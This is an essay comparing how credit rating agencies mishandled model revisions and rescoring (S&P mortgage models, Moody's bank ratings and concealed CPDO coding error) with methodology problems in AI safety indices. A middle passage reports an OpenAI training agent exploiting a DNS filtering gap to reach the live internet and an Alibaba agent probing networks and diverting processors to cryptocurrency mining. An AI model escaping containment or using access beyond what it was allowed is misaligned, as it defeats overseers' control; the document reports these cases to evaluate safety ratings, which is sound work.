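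Raiter blames a lack of staff and computing support. Between 1995 and 2005, the group's revenue grew tenfold and its rating volume five- or sixfold, but its staff did not grow at a similar rate. Managers turned down requests to fund the new model in the 2003, 2004 and 2005 budgets and gave no reasons. Someone at S&P gave another cause in a March 2005 email, complaining that Version 6.0 of the model could have been out months earlier if staff hadn't had to "massage" the subprime and Alt-A numbers to preserve market share. Version 6.0 was probably the model based on 2.8 million loans. Both explanations can be true, since massaging the numbers left analysts less time to finish the model.

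Moody's also had trouble maintaining its model for prime mortgages. In January 2006 an employee warned that failing to recalibrate it would create a growing number of inconsistencies, as had happened through most of 2004.

Raiter argues that if S&P had adopted the new model by early 2005, deals containing the worst loans would no longer have been profitable. This is plausible, because more protection makes a deal more expensive for its sponsor. Raiter also thinks that applying each new model to existing securities, which S&P refused to do, would have warned investors in 2005. But the March 2005 email suggests that the new model would not have fixed the ratings that mattered most. Its author wrote that protection needed to rise for subprime slices rated B and BB and for Alt-A slices rated B, BB and BBB, but didn't list the AAA slices, whose failure did the most damage. If borrowers had taken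 out most of the 2.8 million loans while prices were rising, data on those loans could not show what a national fall would do.

The agencies' main defense was that virtually no one, including regulators and investors, had expected such a fall in house prices. S&P's president, Deven Sharma, made this argument to a House committee in October 2008. It is partly true. In July 2005 Ben Bernanke, then chair of the President's Council of Economic Advisers, called a national decline unlikely and said the country had never had one.

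But a AAA rating should hold up in conditions much worse than the usual forecast. According to Silver, S&P simulated such conditions in 2005, with house prices falling 20 percent over two years, and concluded that its highly rated mortgage securities would withstand them. Part of the error was therefore in how S&P estimated the losses from falling prices. The defense also does not explain the delay, because S&P's analysts found the problem in 2004, when prices were still rising.

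### Testing the AI Safety Index against a later event

AI safety raters face a similar problem, since they choose indicators using what they know about earlier models. In its summer 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute kept 35 indicators from the previous edition alongside the two new ones on incidents and military work. It changed so little in order to let readers follow each company's practices over time, which is a good reason. But it also admits that the index probably understates the harm AI is doing because it relies on benchmarks and documented incidents. It has trouble measuring harms such as AI-associated psychosis, damage to education and the concentration of power.

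An event in September 2026, after the institute had stopped collecting evidence, can be used to test the 37 indicators. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models after agent bypasses internet* (2026), a news agency story based on OpenAI's own report, describes an agent that OpenAI was training to search a stored copy of the web without access to the live internet. The agent found a gap in the filtering of the domain name system, which translates website names into network addresses, and used it to reach a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run and then paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. OpenAI's argument that the training was safe, known as a safety case, had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet.

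OpenAI resumed training on October 1 after an 11-day pause, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026). Later that month, Campbell reported in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* (2026) that the company had made the new rule on internet access after a series of incidents.

Five of the institute's indicators could plausibly reflect the event. The last column of the table shows how much OpenAI's overall score would change if its mark on the indicator in that row moved by one full letter, assuming that indicators within a domain count equally.

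| Indicator | How reviewers might use the event | Change in overall score |
|---|---|---|
| Major safety incidents and response | Record the escape and judge OpenAI's response | 0.02 |
| Internal monitoring and control | Treat the escape as a failure of controls | 0.04 |
| Existential safety strategy | Doubt that OpenAI can contain its models, or credit the pause | 0.04 |
| Serious incident reporting | Credit OpenAI for publishing a report | 0.02 |
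| Risk treatment | Nothing until OpenAI changes its safety framework | 0.04 |

The incidents indicator is the closest match, though the institute defines it as covering a company's AI products, and a model in training isn't a product. Reviewers would probably count the escape anyway, because the institute has already listed a similar incident under Alibaba. During a training run, an Alibaba agent probed internal networks, opened a connection to an outside computer and diverted processors to mining cryptocurrency. The company's firewall flagged the activity before the research team noticed it.

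Internal monitoring should be the most relevant indicator, but companies earn credit on it mainly for concrete plans. OpenAI's entry describes a system that monitors its internal coding agents. A plan with an undiscovered gap would earn the same credit as a plan without one. The six risk assessment indicators would probably not reflect the event at all, because they concern companies' current flagship models. For tests of dangerous capabilities, the institute looks at public releases because companies disclose too little about internal use.

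If OpenAI lost a full letter on all five indicators, its overall score would fall from 2.28 to 2.12, which is still a C. OpenAI would more likely lose on the first three and gain on incident reporting, which would bring its score to about 2.19.

A small drop in OpenAI's score may be fair, since the company stopped the run and told the public. A rival could have the same gap and not know it. The index is weak here because no indicator measures how well a company contains its models during training, so readers can't tell whether the other eight companies are safer. Marking down only the companies that report an escape would also give the others a reason not to report theirs. An indicator for containment could record whether agents in training can reach the live internet and whether outsiders have tried to break the restrictions. OpenAI would have scored badly on internet access in September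 and better by the end of October.

### Scoring well by writing documents

Companies can see from a fixed public rubric what to produce, and documents are often the easiest thing to produce. In its summer 2025 edition, the Future of Life Institute listed ways for companies to improve future scores "with relatively modest effort". About half of the 20 suggestions were mainly to write a new document or improve an existing one. The institute advised four companies to publish a full whistleblowing policy, and asked every company for a first concrete plan, "however imperfect", for controlling AI at or above human level. Other suggestions required more substantial work, such as fixing DeepSeek's extreme vulnerability to jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards).

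Publishing a document can be a real improvement. Employees are better protected if they can read the whistleblowing policy, and outsiders can hold a company to a plan only if they have seen it.

The institute's reviewers seem to have looked beyond the documents. Anthropic had published its whistleblowing policy by summer 2026, yet its governance grade fell from A- to B over the year. Reviewers thought Meta's policy was reasonable but marked the company down for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement. A rater such as SaferAI, which has fixed criteria for what documents contain, has less room to consider evidence outside them.

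The choice of indicators can still give paperwork more weight in a rating. Between summer 2025 and summer 2026, the institute dropped two outside tests of how well models resist attack, by Gray Swan and Cisco, and added a set of benchmarks from the Center for AI Safety that partly replace them. It also added three indicators for whether a company had signed or endorsed a document: the EU's code of practice, the safety commitments made at a 2024 summit in Seoul, and a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence. Signing the code brings some obligations, but signing a document is much easier than building a model that resists attack.

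### Signs that a method is out of date

One warning sign is that every company scores about the same on an indicator. The right response depends on whether they all pass or all fail. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 solved 96 percent of the challenges in Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, and the company acknowledged that the latest models had nearly exhausted tests of this type. A rater that still gives credit for running such a test should ask for a harder one, because the old test can't measure how much more capable the next model is.

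An indicator may still be useful when every company fails it. In summer 2026, the Future of Life Institute found that no company had run a human uplift trial on its flagship model. These trials measure how much a model helps people do something dangerous. A year earlier, the institute had credited Anthropic with the only such trials on biological risk. Dropping the indicator because it no longer separated companies would hide a decline across the industry.

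Incidents that match no indicator are a stronger sign. A mother sued Character.AI and Google in 2024 over her son's suicide, but the institute had no indicator for the harm itself until 2026. The institute had also recorded the Alibaba case, a warning about containment, before OpenAI's agent escaped. A rater can keep a list of serious incidents and check which indicator, if any, should have lowered the company's score beforehand. One unmatched incident may be a fluke, but a second of the same kind at a different company is a good reason to draft a new indicator.

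Raters should also look for written comments that contradict the grades. Between the summer 2025 and summer 2026 editions, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta each weakened or removed a commitment to stop development if the risk became too high. One reviewer wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Yet all three companies received higher grades for their frameworks than a year before:

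| Company | Summer 2025 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | D+ | C |
| Meta | D+ | C- |

The grades may still be right, because the new frameworks are more detailed in other ways. Also, three of the seven reviewers had not served on the summer 2025 panel. But the contradiction suggests that a company can gain more from adding detail than it loses by dropping its most important promise. The institute could test this by asking reviewers to grade the old and new frameworks side by side.

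### Deciding whether to revise now

None of these signs proves that a method is wrong, and changing it too readily would leave readers with no trend to follow. A rater can compare the two costs with a simple rule. It should revise now, and not wait for its next planned revision, if

p × b × n > c × (1 − r)

Here p is the chance that the suspected blind spot is real, b is the average error it would cause in companies' scores, in points on a 0-to-100 scale, and n is the number of editions the rater would publish under the old method while waiting. The left side is the total expected error from waiting over those editions.

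The harm from an extra break in the series is c. To measure c in the same units, the rater can ask users how large an average error they would accept in a single edition to keep the series unbroken. If the rater can recalculate some old scores under the new method, the break does less harm, and r is the share of lost comparability that this restores.

Suppose users would accept an error of 10 points, and recalculating old scores would restore half the comparability. The break is then equivalent to an error of 10 × 0.5 = 5 points. All the numbers in the table are invented to show how the rule works.

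| Situation | p | b | n | Expected cost of waiting | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two similar escapes, next revision a year away | 0.7 | 6 | 2 | 8.4 | Revise now |
| Two similar escapes, revision planned after one more edition | 0.7 | 6 | 1 | 4.2 | Wait |
| One unconfirmed report, next revision a year away | 0.2 | 6 | 2 | 2.4 | Wait and investigate |
| Possible large blind spot, next revision two years away | 0.5 | 15 | 4 | 30 | Revise now |

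In the first case, the rater would wait if it could not recalculate any old scores, because the loss from the break would then be 10 points. In the third, a small investigation could change the decision. If it raised p from 0.2 to 0.6, the expected loss from waiting would rise to 7.2 points.

Revising the method disrupts comparisons with earlier editions once, but the error recurs in every edition until the method changes. If no revision is planned, the error can recur indefinitely, and its total harm will eventually exceed any fixed harm from the disruption. S&P was in roughly this position when its managers refused to fund the new mortgage model three years in a row.

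The rule treats errors in both directions alike, but overstating a dangerous developer's safety is usually worse than understating a careful developer's. A rater that agrees could count overstatements double when it estimates b.

It should estimate b from fresh grades rather than from the weights in its existing method. Reviewers could grade a few companies again using the new evidence and no fixed weights, and the results could be compared with the published scores. With the existing weights, if the Future of Life Institute added containment as a fifth indicator of existential safety, containment would count for about 3 percent of the overall score. A 50-point error on containment would then shift the total by less than two points, and following the rule would almost always mean waiting.

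## Rescoring what was rated under the old method

A rater that revises its method can leave its old scores alone and use the new method only for new ratings, which credit analysts call grandfathering. It can also rescore everything at once or in stages, usually starting with the scores it most expects to change.

In March 2006, an S&P employee sat on a panel with people from Moody's and Fitch and described in an email how they said their agencies treated old ratings when criteria changed. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations later published the email. Moody's official position was that it reviewed old securities under new criteria, but its panelist admitted that it lacked the staff to review thousands of them and concentrated on those it thought most at risk. The Fitch panelist said his agency grandfathered old ratings because anything else would be "unfair".

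Fitch's reason has some appeal, since the bank had designed its security to meet the rules at the time. But investors use a rating to judge how risky a security is now, and the bank's past compliance doesn't make them any safer.

### Moody's rescores the banks in stages

In early 2007 Moody's began applying a new method, Joint Default Analysis, to more than 1,000 banks in over 90 countries. The method took account of how willing and able a government was to rescue a failing bank. In simplified form, bondholders lose money only if the bank fails and nobody rescues it. If a bank has a 2 percent chance of failing and the government would rescue it 95 percent of the time, the bondholders' risk of loss is 0.1 percent. If the government would rescue it only 80 percent of the time, the risk is 0.4 percent. The rating therefore depends heavily on an assumption about government rescues that analysts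 can rarely test.

In the first stage, in February, Moody's upgraded 43 banks and raised 16 European banks to Aaa. Analysts had expected upgrades of one or two notches, but Iceland's three main banks rose by four or five. According to The Irish Times' *Moody's accused of undermining own ratings system*, an analyst at Dresdner Kleinwort warned that Moody's was losing the ability to distinguish between banks. Royal Bank of Scotland objected that the new ratings made a bond from the Icelandic bank Kaupthing look as safe as British government debt. Antonio Carballo of Moody's replied that no leading European bank had defaulted in 50 years, because governments typically rescued them.

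Moody's was partly trying to satisfy its users. Chris Mahoney, who chaired its credit policy committee, told Euromoney that since the Enron scandal the market had wanted methods that outsiders could use to reach nearly the same rating. The new method was easier to follow, but few people believed its results.

Moody's paused the rollout in March and consulted the market. It wanted to apply more judgment to its "formulaic external support assumptions", according to Investment Executive's *Moody's adjusts JDA roll out schedule*. Risk.net's *Moody's backtracks on bank ratings* reports that Mahoney conceded some of the new ratings had relied heavily on assumptions of high support. Moody's then lowered those assumptions and promised to reassess every bank it had already rescored, according to Investment Executive's *Moody's announces plan for refinement of joint default analysis methodology*.

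By then Moody's had upgraded 101 banks. In April it downgraded 44 (Gordon-Walker, *Moody's rides out JDA storm*). Of these, 29 lost one notch, 12 lost two and three lost three (Langton, 2007, *Moody's alters ratings on Canadian banks*). The three that lost the most were Icelandic. One of them, Glitnir, had gone from A1 to Aaa in a day in February and ended at Aa3 in April, although its creditworthiness had not changed (Wood, *Broken joints*). Glitnir postponed a $500 million bond for a couple of days because of the uncertainty.

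The critics were right about Iceland, whose banks collapsed in October 2008 and were far too large for the government to rescue. The corrected method had still left Glitnir's rating one notch above where it started.

Because Moody's worked in stages, it found the problem before it had rescored most of the 1,000 banks. But it tested the method on published ratings, which bond buyers were already using. Moody's could have seen from a trial run that 16 European banks would reach Aaa, and asked outsiders about those results before publishing them. The episode also made Moody's more reluctant to admit its next mistake.

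### The CPDO error

On April 27, 2007, two weeks after Gordon-Walker's date for the bank downgrades, a Moody's committee in Europe voted not to downgrade a group of notes from constant proportion debt obligations (CPDOs). Moody's had overrated the notes because of a coding error.

A CPDO was a vehicle that raised money from investors and used it to back large bets that the cost of insuring corporate debt would not rise much. *Constant Proportion Debt Obligations* (Gordy and Willemann, 2010) explains that the vehicle kept investors' cash as security and sold credit default swaps, a form of insurance against a company's default. The swaps covered a list of investment-grade companies and could total 15 times the vehicle's cash. Income from the swaps allowed the first CPDO to promise interest two percentage points above a benchmark bank lending rate, when ordinary AAA corporate bonds paid close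 to the benchmark.

The list of companies changed every six months, so the vehicle closed its old contracts and opened new ones. If insurance had become more expensive in the meantime, it closed the old contracts at a loss. A vehicle with $100 million in cash might have insured $1.5 billion of debt. If the annual price of that insurance rose by half a percentage point when the contracts had four and a half years left, the vehicle would lose about $34 million even if no company defaulted. It would then increase its bets, up to the limit, to win the money back. Once its assets fell to about 10 percent of what investors had put in, it closed, and they lost nearly everything.

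Moody's had never rated anything like this, so it built a model in the summer of 2006 and rated the first notes Aaa that September. By the end of the year it had rated notes from twelve CPDOs. According to an investigation report by the SEC (2010), the US securities regulator, a Moody's analyst in New York was working on a CPDO in January 2007 with an American investment bank whose own model gave different results. The analyst looked for the reason and found an error in Moody's code. The error had raised the model's results by 1.5 to 3.5 notches for eleven of the twelve CPDOs, whose notes had a face value of just under $1 billion.

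Moody's fixed the code on February 12 but did not change the ratings. One committee member had already written to the chair that the risk to the agency's reputation was serious. He was inclined to accept milder assumptions rather than allow even "a hint that the model has a bug".

The committee of senior staff that voted in April thought it could not justify a downgrade without announcing the error, because the notes were performing well. The SEC found that its members had also weighed three things unrelated to credit risk. A downgrade could do the agency more damage when European newspapers were already attacking Joint Default Analysis. It could also hurt investors who had relied on the original ratings, and it would seem to confirm a competitor's criticism of how Moody's rated CPDOs. The agency's own rules required committees to consider only analytical factors relevant to the rating, and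 not to hold back because of the effect on Moody's, an issuer or an investor.

Concern for investors is the most sympathetic of these reasons, but those investors most needed to know about the error. They believed they owned Aaa notes, and their regulators and clients probably believed it too. Anyone who bought later, before the downgrades, also relied on a rating that Moody's knew came from a faulty calculation.

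The committee began downgrading the notes in January 2008 and blamed market conditions. The SEC concluded that this "effectively concealed" the committee's earlier failure to act. The public learned of the error from the *Financial Times* in May 2008. Moody's responded that it had hired the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell to review its CPDO ratings, which covered 44 European securities worth about $4 billion. In July it admitted that some committee members had considered inappropriate factors, and it later dismissed three managers.

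Moody's denied the *Financial Times*' allegation that new CPDOs still received Aaa after the correction because Moody's had made two other changes to the model that offset it. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell found that committee members had not changed the method to mask the error, according to IBTimes' *Moody's takes disciplinary action after CPDO ratings review*. Moody's also said that the notes should have started at Aa. The law firm's finding and the SEC's finding of concealment can both be true, because the first is about changes to the model and the second is about what the committee told the public. The SEC did not say whether anyone had changed the model to hide the error. The January email shows that one person proposed something close to this, but not that the committee agreed.

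The SEC was unsure that it had jurisdiction, so it did not bring fraud charges. The committee had met in France and Britain, and European banks had arranged the notes and marketed them in Europe. Moody's had applied to register with the SEC in June 2007, and its application described rating procedures that the committee had broken two months earlier. The executive who certified the application did not know that the committee had broken them. By the time the SEC published its report, Congress had given US courts jurisdiction over some frauds committed abroad, and the SEC warned rating agencies that it would use the new power.

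Even an honest correction would have left the ratings far too high. Gordy and Willemann tested the models that Moody's and S&P used against actual prices of default insurance. S&P's model had also produced AAA ratings, though it had no known coding error of any importance. In 10 million simulations of that model starting from March 2007, the annual price of insurance never rose above 1.02 percent within a year, but the actual price reached 1.445 percent by February 2008. They found the same weakness in Moody's model, and undoing the changes that the agency was suspected of making hardly helped. If the models had assigned a realistic probability to such prices, the notes could not have been rated investment grade. One CPDO defaulted in November 2007, eight months after Moody's had rated it Aaa.

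A rater that corrects one error should not assume that the new score is right. If Moody's had announced the error in its model in February 2007, investors might have asked what else was wrong with the model, but Moody's silence made them less likely to ask.

Moody's handled another coding error much better the next year. On September 4, 2008, it announced a mistake in the model it had been using since late June to monitor CPDOs, according to *CPDOs under review as Moody's announces further error*. It put notes worth €854 million under review, said cuts of one or two notches were likely, and expected to finish by September 15. The *Financial Times* had already exposed the first error, so disclosing this one probably hurt the agency less than another scandal would have.

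### Old mortgage ratings under newer models

The agencies knew that their models for rating mortgage securities were improving but mostly left the old ratings alone. In July 2006 S&P updated its model, which had not kept up with the riskier loans of the boom, and concluded that subprime deals needed 40 percent more protection against losses. For example, a new $100 million pool that would have needed a $5 million bottom slice to absorb losses under the old model now needed one of $7 million. S&P required the extra protection for new deals but decided not to retest existing ones, so a AAA rating from August meant a different level of safety than one from June.

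In an email that June, an S&P employee wrote that the mortgage group did not "grandfather" old deals but would make no wholesale rating changes unless a deal's performance got worse. The ratings were supposed to predict whether borrowers would miss payments, but in practice S&P waited for missed payments before changing a rating.

S&P employees had debated the question since at least 2005, when the agency was preparing a new model for CDOs. One wrote that S&P lacked the capacity to run every old deal through the new model, and that some colleagues doubted it would be "the responsible thing to do to the market" even if it could. Another gave the head of ratings surveillance three reasons for leaving old deals alone: S&P had too few staff, the surveillance analysts did not have the same models as the analysts who rated new deals, and wholesale changes could disrupt the market.

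Former employees also told the Senate subcommittee about commercial motives. Raiter testified that the agency avoided re-rating old deals because it feared volatile ratings and lost revenue. Witnesses from both agencies described managers who refused to reappraise existing deals for fear of losing market share, according to *Committee hears of rating agency inertia as crisis built*, another Risk.net report.

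The agencies really were short of staff. In July 2007, someone commenting on a draft Moody's publication noticed that 26 people were monitoring more than 13,000 CDOs, or about 500 each, and suggested leaving out the number of people in case critics made the comparison. But the agencies were very profitable and could have hired more analysts.

For CDOs, S&P compromised by running deals through the old and new models and leaving a rating unchanged if the difference fell within a "tolerance band". This is a reasonable way to avoid changing ratings over small differences between models. But S&P explained the bands poorly, and in February 2006 an employee wrote that they had caused confusion. Investors also cared which model S&P had used. A Goldman Sachs banker complained that one investor had backed out of a deal after learning from S&P that the rating came from the old method. The investor expected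 a downgrade once the new method took effect.

Leaving old ratings alone also affected new ones. The rating of a CDO depended partly on the ratings of the mortgage securities inside it, so a bank could put overrated securities into a new CDO and get an inflated rating for that too. In April 2007 a Moody's employee wrote that if 15 percent of the underlying ratings were inflated, the CDO's ratings would be significantly affected. Some banks also got the old method applied to new deals. In May 2007 a Morgan Stanley banker sent Moody's a list of deals in preparation and thanked the agency for its willingness to grandfather them. A bank that has already bought the assets for a deal has some reason to ask for this, but the investors who buy the finished securities get a rating from a method the agency has already replaced.

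### The mass downgrades

The agencies had begun downgrading mortgage securities in 2006, as more borrowers fell behind on their payments. From July 2007 they did so in bulk. The Senate subcommittee gave these figures:

| Date | Agency | Securities downgraded | Original value |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2007 | S&P | 612 subprime RMBS | $7.3 billion |
| July 2007 | Moody's | 399 subprime RMBS | $5.2 billion |
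| October 2007 | Moody's | More than 270 CDO securities | $10 billion |
| December 2007 | Moody's | Further CDO securities | $14 billion |
| January 30, 2008 | S&P | More than 6,300 subprime RMBS and 1,900 CDO securities | Not stated |

In December Moody's also put CDOs worth another $105 billion under review. Pension funds and insurers had to sell securities that had lost their investment-grade ratings, and investors largely stopped buying new ones. According to Insurance Journal (2011), the subcommittee's staff wrote in their final report that the mass downgrades, perhaps more than any other single event, were "the immediate trigger for the financial crisis".

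The S&P employees who worried about disruption were therefore right that sudden downgrades on this scale do damage. But that did not justify leaving the old ratings alone, because S&P eventually had to downgrade the securities anyway, in a much weaker market. The subcommittee argued that if the agencies had retested old securities in 2006, they would have sent an early signal and perhaps dampened high-risk lending. That seems likely, because S&P rated more than 1,600 RMBS deals and 340 CDO deals in 2006 alone, and banks would have found some of the later ones harder to sell if similar securities had just been downgraded.

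Still, nobody knows how much smaller the crisis would have been. Rescoring in 2006 would also have forced some sales. Many of the 2007 downgrades reflected missed payments, and those borrowers would have fallen behind regardless of what S&P did with its old ratings.

The risk of disruption is a better argument for public notice than for delay. An agency can announce the new method, name the securities it affects and give a date for the new ratings. Some holders will sell early, but all holders will have the same information. In mid-2007 a UBS employee wrote that Moody's was meeting with various investment banks and seemed to be working out when to start downgrading and "how much damage they're going to cause". If an agency discusses its timing privately with banks, they can sell to investors who don't know that downgrades are coming.

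By October 2007, someone at S&P had proposed that the agency end grandfathering and rescore every affected deal within 12 months of a model change. Regulators later set legal deadlines for rescoring.

### Models still in use

Raters of AI developers have less reason to fear disruption, and rescoring also takes less work for most of them. When the Future of Life Institute added two indicators for nine companies, its staff had 18 new entries to research. SaferAI's full set of 780 judgments is large for a small team, but S&P had thousands of deals, each with thousands of loans. A rater that scores documents should normally rescore every company under the new method and publish all the results on the same day. It should do a trial run first to avoid repeating Moody's mistake with the banks.

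Retesting older models makes a revision more expensive. Gray Swan's cheating benchmark alone requires at least 125 runs for each model. But if the company made the scenarios harder and tested only new releases, older models would keep their scores from the easier test and could look safer than their replacements. This would matter to the many customers who stay with an older model for months because it is cheaper or because they have built software around it.

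A rater should rescore a model for as long as people can use it. If the model runs only on the developer's computers, rescoring can end when the developer withdraws it. Models with downloadable weights, such as many of those from DeepSeek and Alibaba, can stay in use indefinitely because anyone can keep a copy. The rater could stop rescoring these models once their use falls below a level announced in advance.

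A rater that cannot afford to retest everything has to choose an order. When Moody's reviewed only some old ratings after a change of method, it picked those it considered most likely to move by several notches. That ignores how many people rely on each rating. If retesting costs about the same for every model, a better measure is the number of users multiplied by the expected error in the old score. The figures here are invented:

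| Older model | Users (millions) | Expected error (points) | Users × error | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Widely used assistant | 40 | 2 | 80 | Second |
| Coding agent | 12 | 15 | 180 | First |
| Rarely used research model | 1 | 20 | 20 | Third |

Moody's would have started with the research model. Either way, the rater has to guess the errors before it measures them, and whatever the old method missed may also distort the guess. So it should also retest a random sample of the models it planned to skip. If it retests 20 and none of the scores changes much, it can be about 95 percent confident that fewer than 14 percent of the skipped scores are badly wrong. If several change much, it should retest the rest.

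Raters can make rescoring easier by keeping full records of their tests. If only the grading rules change, they can regrade the old runs without access to the model, even if its developer has withdrawn it. If the tasks change, the old records won't help, and a withdrawn model should keep its last score, marked with the date and the version of the test.

### Corrected evidence

Sometimes the method was sound but the rater got a fact wrong. A researcher may have missed a published policy, or a grading program may have counted failed runs as passes. The rater should correct the score in full as soon as it confirms the mistake, without waiting for the next edition, and should label the change as a correction. It should do so whatever the effect on its reputation.

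A rater that finds a mistake in one score should also look for it in others. Suppose one of the six companies whose reports Stanford's researchers compiled themselves showed that the researchers' AI agent had overlooked a document. The researchers should then check the other five reports too. Otherwise only the companies that complain will get corrections, and companies complain about scores that are too low, so an error in a developer's favor can last much longer. Moody's discovered its overrating of the CPDOs only because an outside bank had built its own model and got different results. Raters can invite such checks by publishing their evidence, as SaferAI does, or, where test items must stay secret, by letting an outsider rerun a sample.

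Events after the cutoff date belong in the next edition, or in a dated notice if they are serious. If a company abandons a policy a month after the rater stops collecting evidence, the old score was still right when the rater set it.

### Companies dropped from an index

An index may drop a company because it has stopped developing advanced models, because another company has bought it, or because the rater can't cover everyone. The company's last score will stay in search results and old reports for years. S&P's rating of the first CPDO is a warning about what can happen after coverage ends. S&P cut it to B and then withdrew the rating on October 23, 2008. Less than a month later, a hypothetical CPDO that Gordy and Willemann had built to imitate the first one lost nearly all its value. Anyone who judged S&P only by its ratings still in force would have missed this case.

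When a rater drops a company, it should mark the company's last score as withdrawn, give the date and the reason, and keep the evidence public. It need not rescore the company under later methods unless people still use the company's models, in which case it should keep rating the models even if it no longer rates the company. The rater should announce in advance its criteria for dropping companies, so that a developer can't escape a bad grade by refusing to cooperate.

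Dropping a company can also create a false trend. If the Future of Life Institute's nine companies averaged 1.5 and the institute dropped Mistral, which scored 0.33, the average would rise to about 1.65 even though no company had improved. The rater should recalculate the previous edition's average using only the companies that appear in both editions.

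## Separating a change of method from a change of conduct

In December 2025 the team behind Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index reported that developers' average score had fallen from 58 out of 100 to about 41 in a year. Four of the researchers announced the result in *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), an article from the university's Institute for Human-Centered AI. But the team had also rewritten the indicators, changed the list of companies and collected some of the evidence differently. The article mentions the new criteria only in passing, and someone who read only the title would attribute the whole 17-point drop to the companies' behavior.

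### How much of the fall in transparency is real

Most of the fall comes from the list of companies. Stanford CRFM scored nine companies in both years. It dropped five others after 2024 and added DeepSeek, Alibaba, xAI and Midjourney, which scored 32, 26, 14 and 14. The averages can be worked out one step at a time:

| Companies and year | Average score | Change from the row above |
|---|---|---|
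| All 14 companies, 2024 | 57.9 | |
| The nine scored in both years, 2024 | 55.3 | −2.6 |
| The same nine, 2025 | 49.2 | −6.1 |
| All 13 companies, 2025 | 40.7 | −8.5 |

About 11 of the 17 points therefore come from comparing different companies. Only the 6-point fall among the nine could reflect changed conduct, and it is an average of very different results:

| Company | 2024 | 2025 | Change | Who compiled the 2025 report |
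|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 64 | 95 | +31 | Company |
| Writer | 56 | 72 | +16 | Company |
| Amazon | 41 | 39 | −2 | Company |
| Anthropic | 51 | 46 | −5 | Stanford team |
| Google | 47 | 41 | −6 | Company |
| AI21 Labs | 75 | 66 | −9 | Company |
| OpenAI | 49 | 35 | −14 | Company |
| Meta | 60 | 31 | −29 | Company |
| Mistral | 55 | 18 | −37 | Stanford team |

The new indicators were often stricter. Earlier editions required developers to describe several risks, while *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) requires a taxonomy of the risks they considered when developing the model. A company that published the same description again could lose the point without having become more secretive.

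When indicators become stricter, a rise in score is easier to interpret than a fall. IBM gained 31 points under the stricter indicators, so it very probably discloses more than before. OpenAI's loss of 14 points could come from the stricter indicators, from OpenAI disclosing less, or from both.

How the team collects evidence can also affect scores. Between 2023 and 2024, the average rose from 37 to 58 on the same 100 indicators, after the team began asking companies to submit reports. Those reports made new information public on an average of 16.6 indicators per company. All nine companies in the table submitted a report in 2024, but Mistral and Anthropic did not in 2025. Mistral's score then fell by 37 points and Anthropic's by only 5, so the missing report can't fully explain Mistral's drop. Declining to report is a kind of conduct in a transparency index, because the public learns less.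 It is still worth showing separately, since a company may refuse to fill in a researcher's form but still publish its own documents.

Some of the decline is certainly real, and anyone can check the evidence without relying on a score. AI21 Labs disclosed its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 and stopped in 2025. The indicators on compute stayed largely the same, so about three of the nine points AI21 lost reflect a change in its conduct. Stanford HAI adds that Meta released no technical report for its Llama 4 model, and that Google published its documents on Gemini 2.5 so late that British lawmakers questioned the company.

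The evidence supports the claim that several large developers disclosed less in 2025 than in 2024, but not that disclosure fell by 17 points, or even 6, because nobody has published scores for the 2025 evidence using the old indicators. Comparing 2025 with 2023, when the average was 37, is even harder because both the evidence rules and the indicators changed.

Rankings avoid part of this problem, because raising the standard equally for every company does not change their order. Among the six companies scored in all three editions, Meta fell from first to last and OpenAI from second to fifth. But the order can also change when an index starts scoring different things, and the 2025 edition added groups of indicators on subjects such as monitoring after release.

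### SaferAI's two sets of ratings

SaferAI published its first ratings in October 2024 and a second set in July 2025. Anthropic and Google DeepMind both scored lower the second time. Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025) reported that SaferAI had run "the same analysis" in both years, but the method had changed in almost every respect:

| | October 2024 | July 2025 |
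|---|---|---|
| Scale | 0 to 5 | 0 to 100 percent |
| Evidence | All public documents | Safety frameworks only |
| Dimensions | Risk identification, tolerance and analysis, mitigation | The same three subjects, plus governance |

SaferAI gave Anthropic its top score in 2024, 2.2 out of 5, which *Some Top AI Labs Have 'Very Weak' Risk Management, Study Finds* (Chow, 2024) reported as "moderate". Anthropic led again in July 2025 with 35 percent, but SaferAI now called every company "weak" or worse. Anthropic's score fell by 9 percentage points only if 2.2 out of 5 equals 44 percent, which assumes that the old scale ran evenly from nothing to perfection and that both versions defined perfection the same way.

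SaferAI had already planned the governance dimension. In *Towards Quantitative AI Risk Management*, which describes the first method, SaferAI said it wanted to add internal governance but feared counting the same practices twice. The dimension scores it later published show how much this addition mattered. The second column below is the average of the other three dimensions.

| Company | Without governance | With governance |
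|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 33 | 33 |
| Anthropic | 29 | 34 |
| Google DeepMind | 23 | 20 |
| Meta | 23 | 21 |

Adding governance raised Anthropic's score, so it can't be why the score fell. It lowered Google DeepMind's score by about 3 points. Semafor reported that Meta had "leapfrogged" Google DeepMind, which had scored twice as much as Meta in 2024. On these later figures, the two companies tie if governance is excluded. Anthropic's lead over OpenAI also comes entirely from governance.

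Narrowing the evidence to frameworks probably hurt Google DeepMind as well. The company complained that the 2025 report did not take all its safety work into account. Anthropic's case is less clear because its conduct changed too. SaferAI's 2025 score covered a new version of Anthropic's safety policy that the 2024 score did not. Without scores for both versions under one method, outsiders can't tell how much of Anthropic's fall came from the new policy and how much from the new method.

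xAI is easier to judge. It scored 0 in 2024 because, as SaferAI's founder Siméon Campos told Chow, it had barely published anything about risk management. It scored 18 percent in 2025, after publishing a draft framework. A company with almost nothing to assess would have scored close to zero under either method, so nearly all of that rise came from xAI.

Readers could find support for either an upward or a downward trend. MLex's *AI companies' risk-management regimes are largely inadequate, reports find* summarized the July 2025 ratings from SaferAI and the Future of Life Institute as showing that leading developers were "generally improving", although SaferAI had just given two of the best-known companies lower scores.

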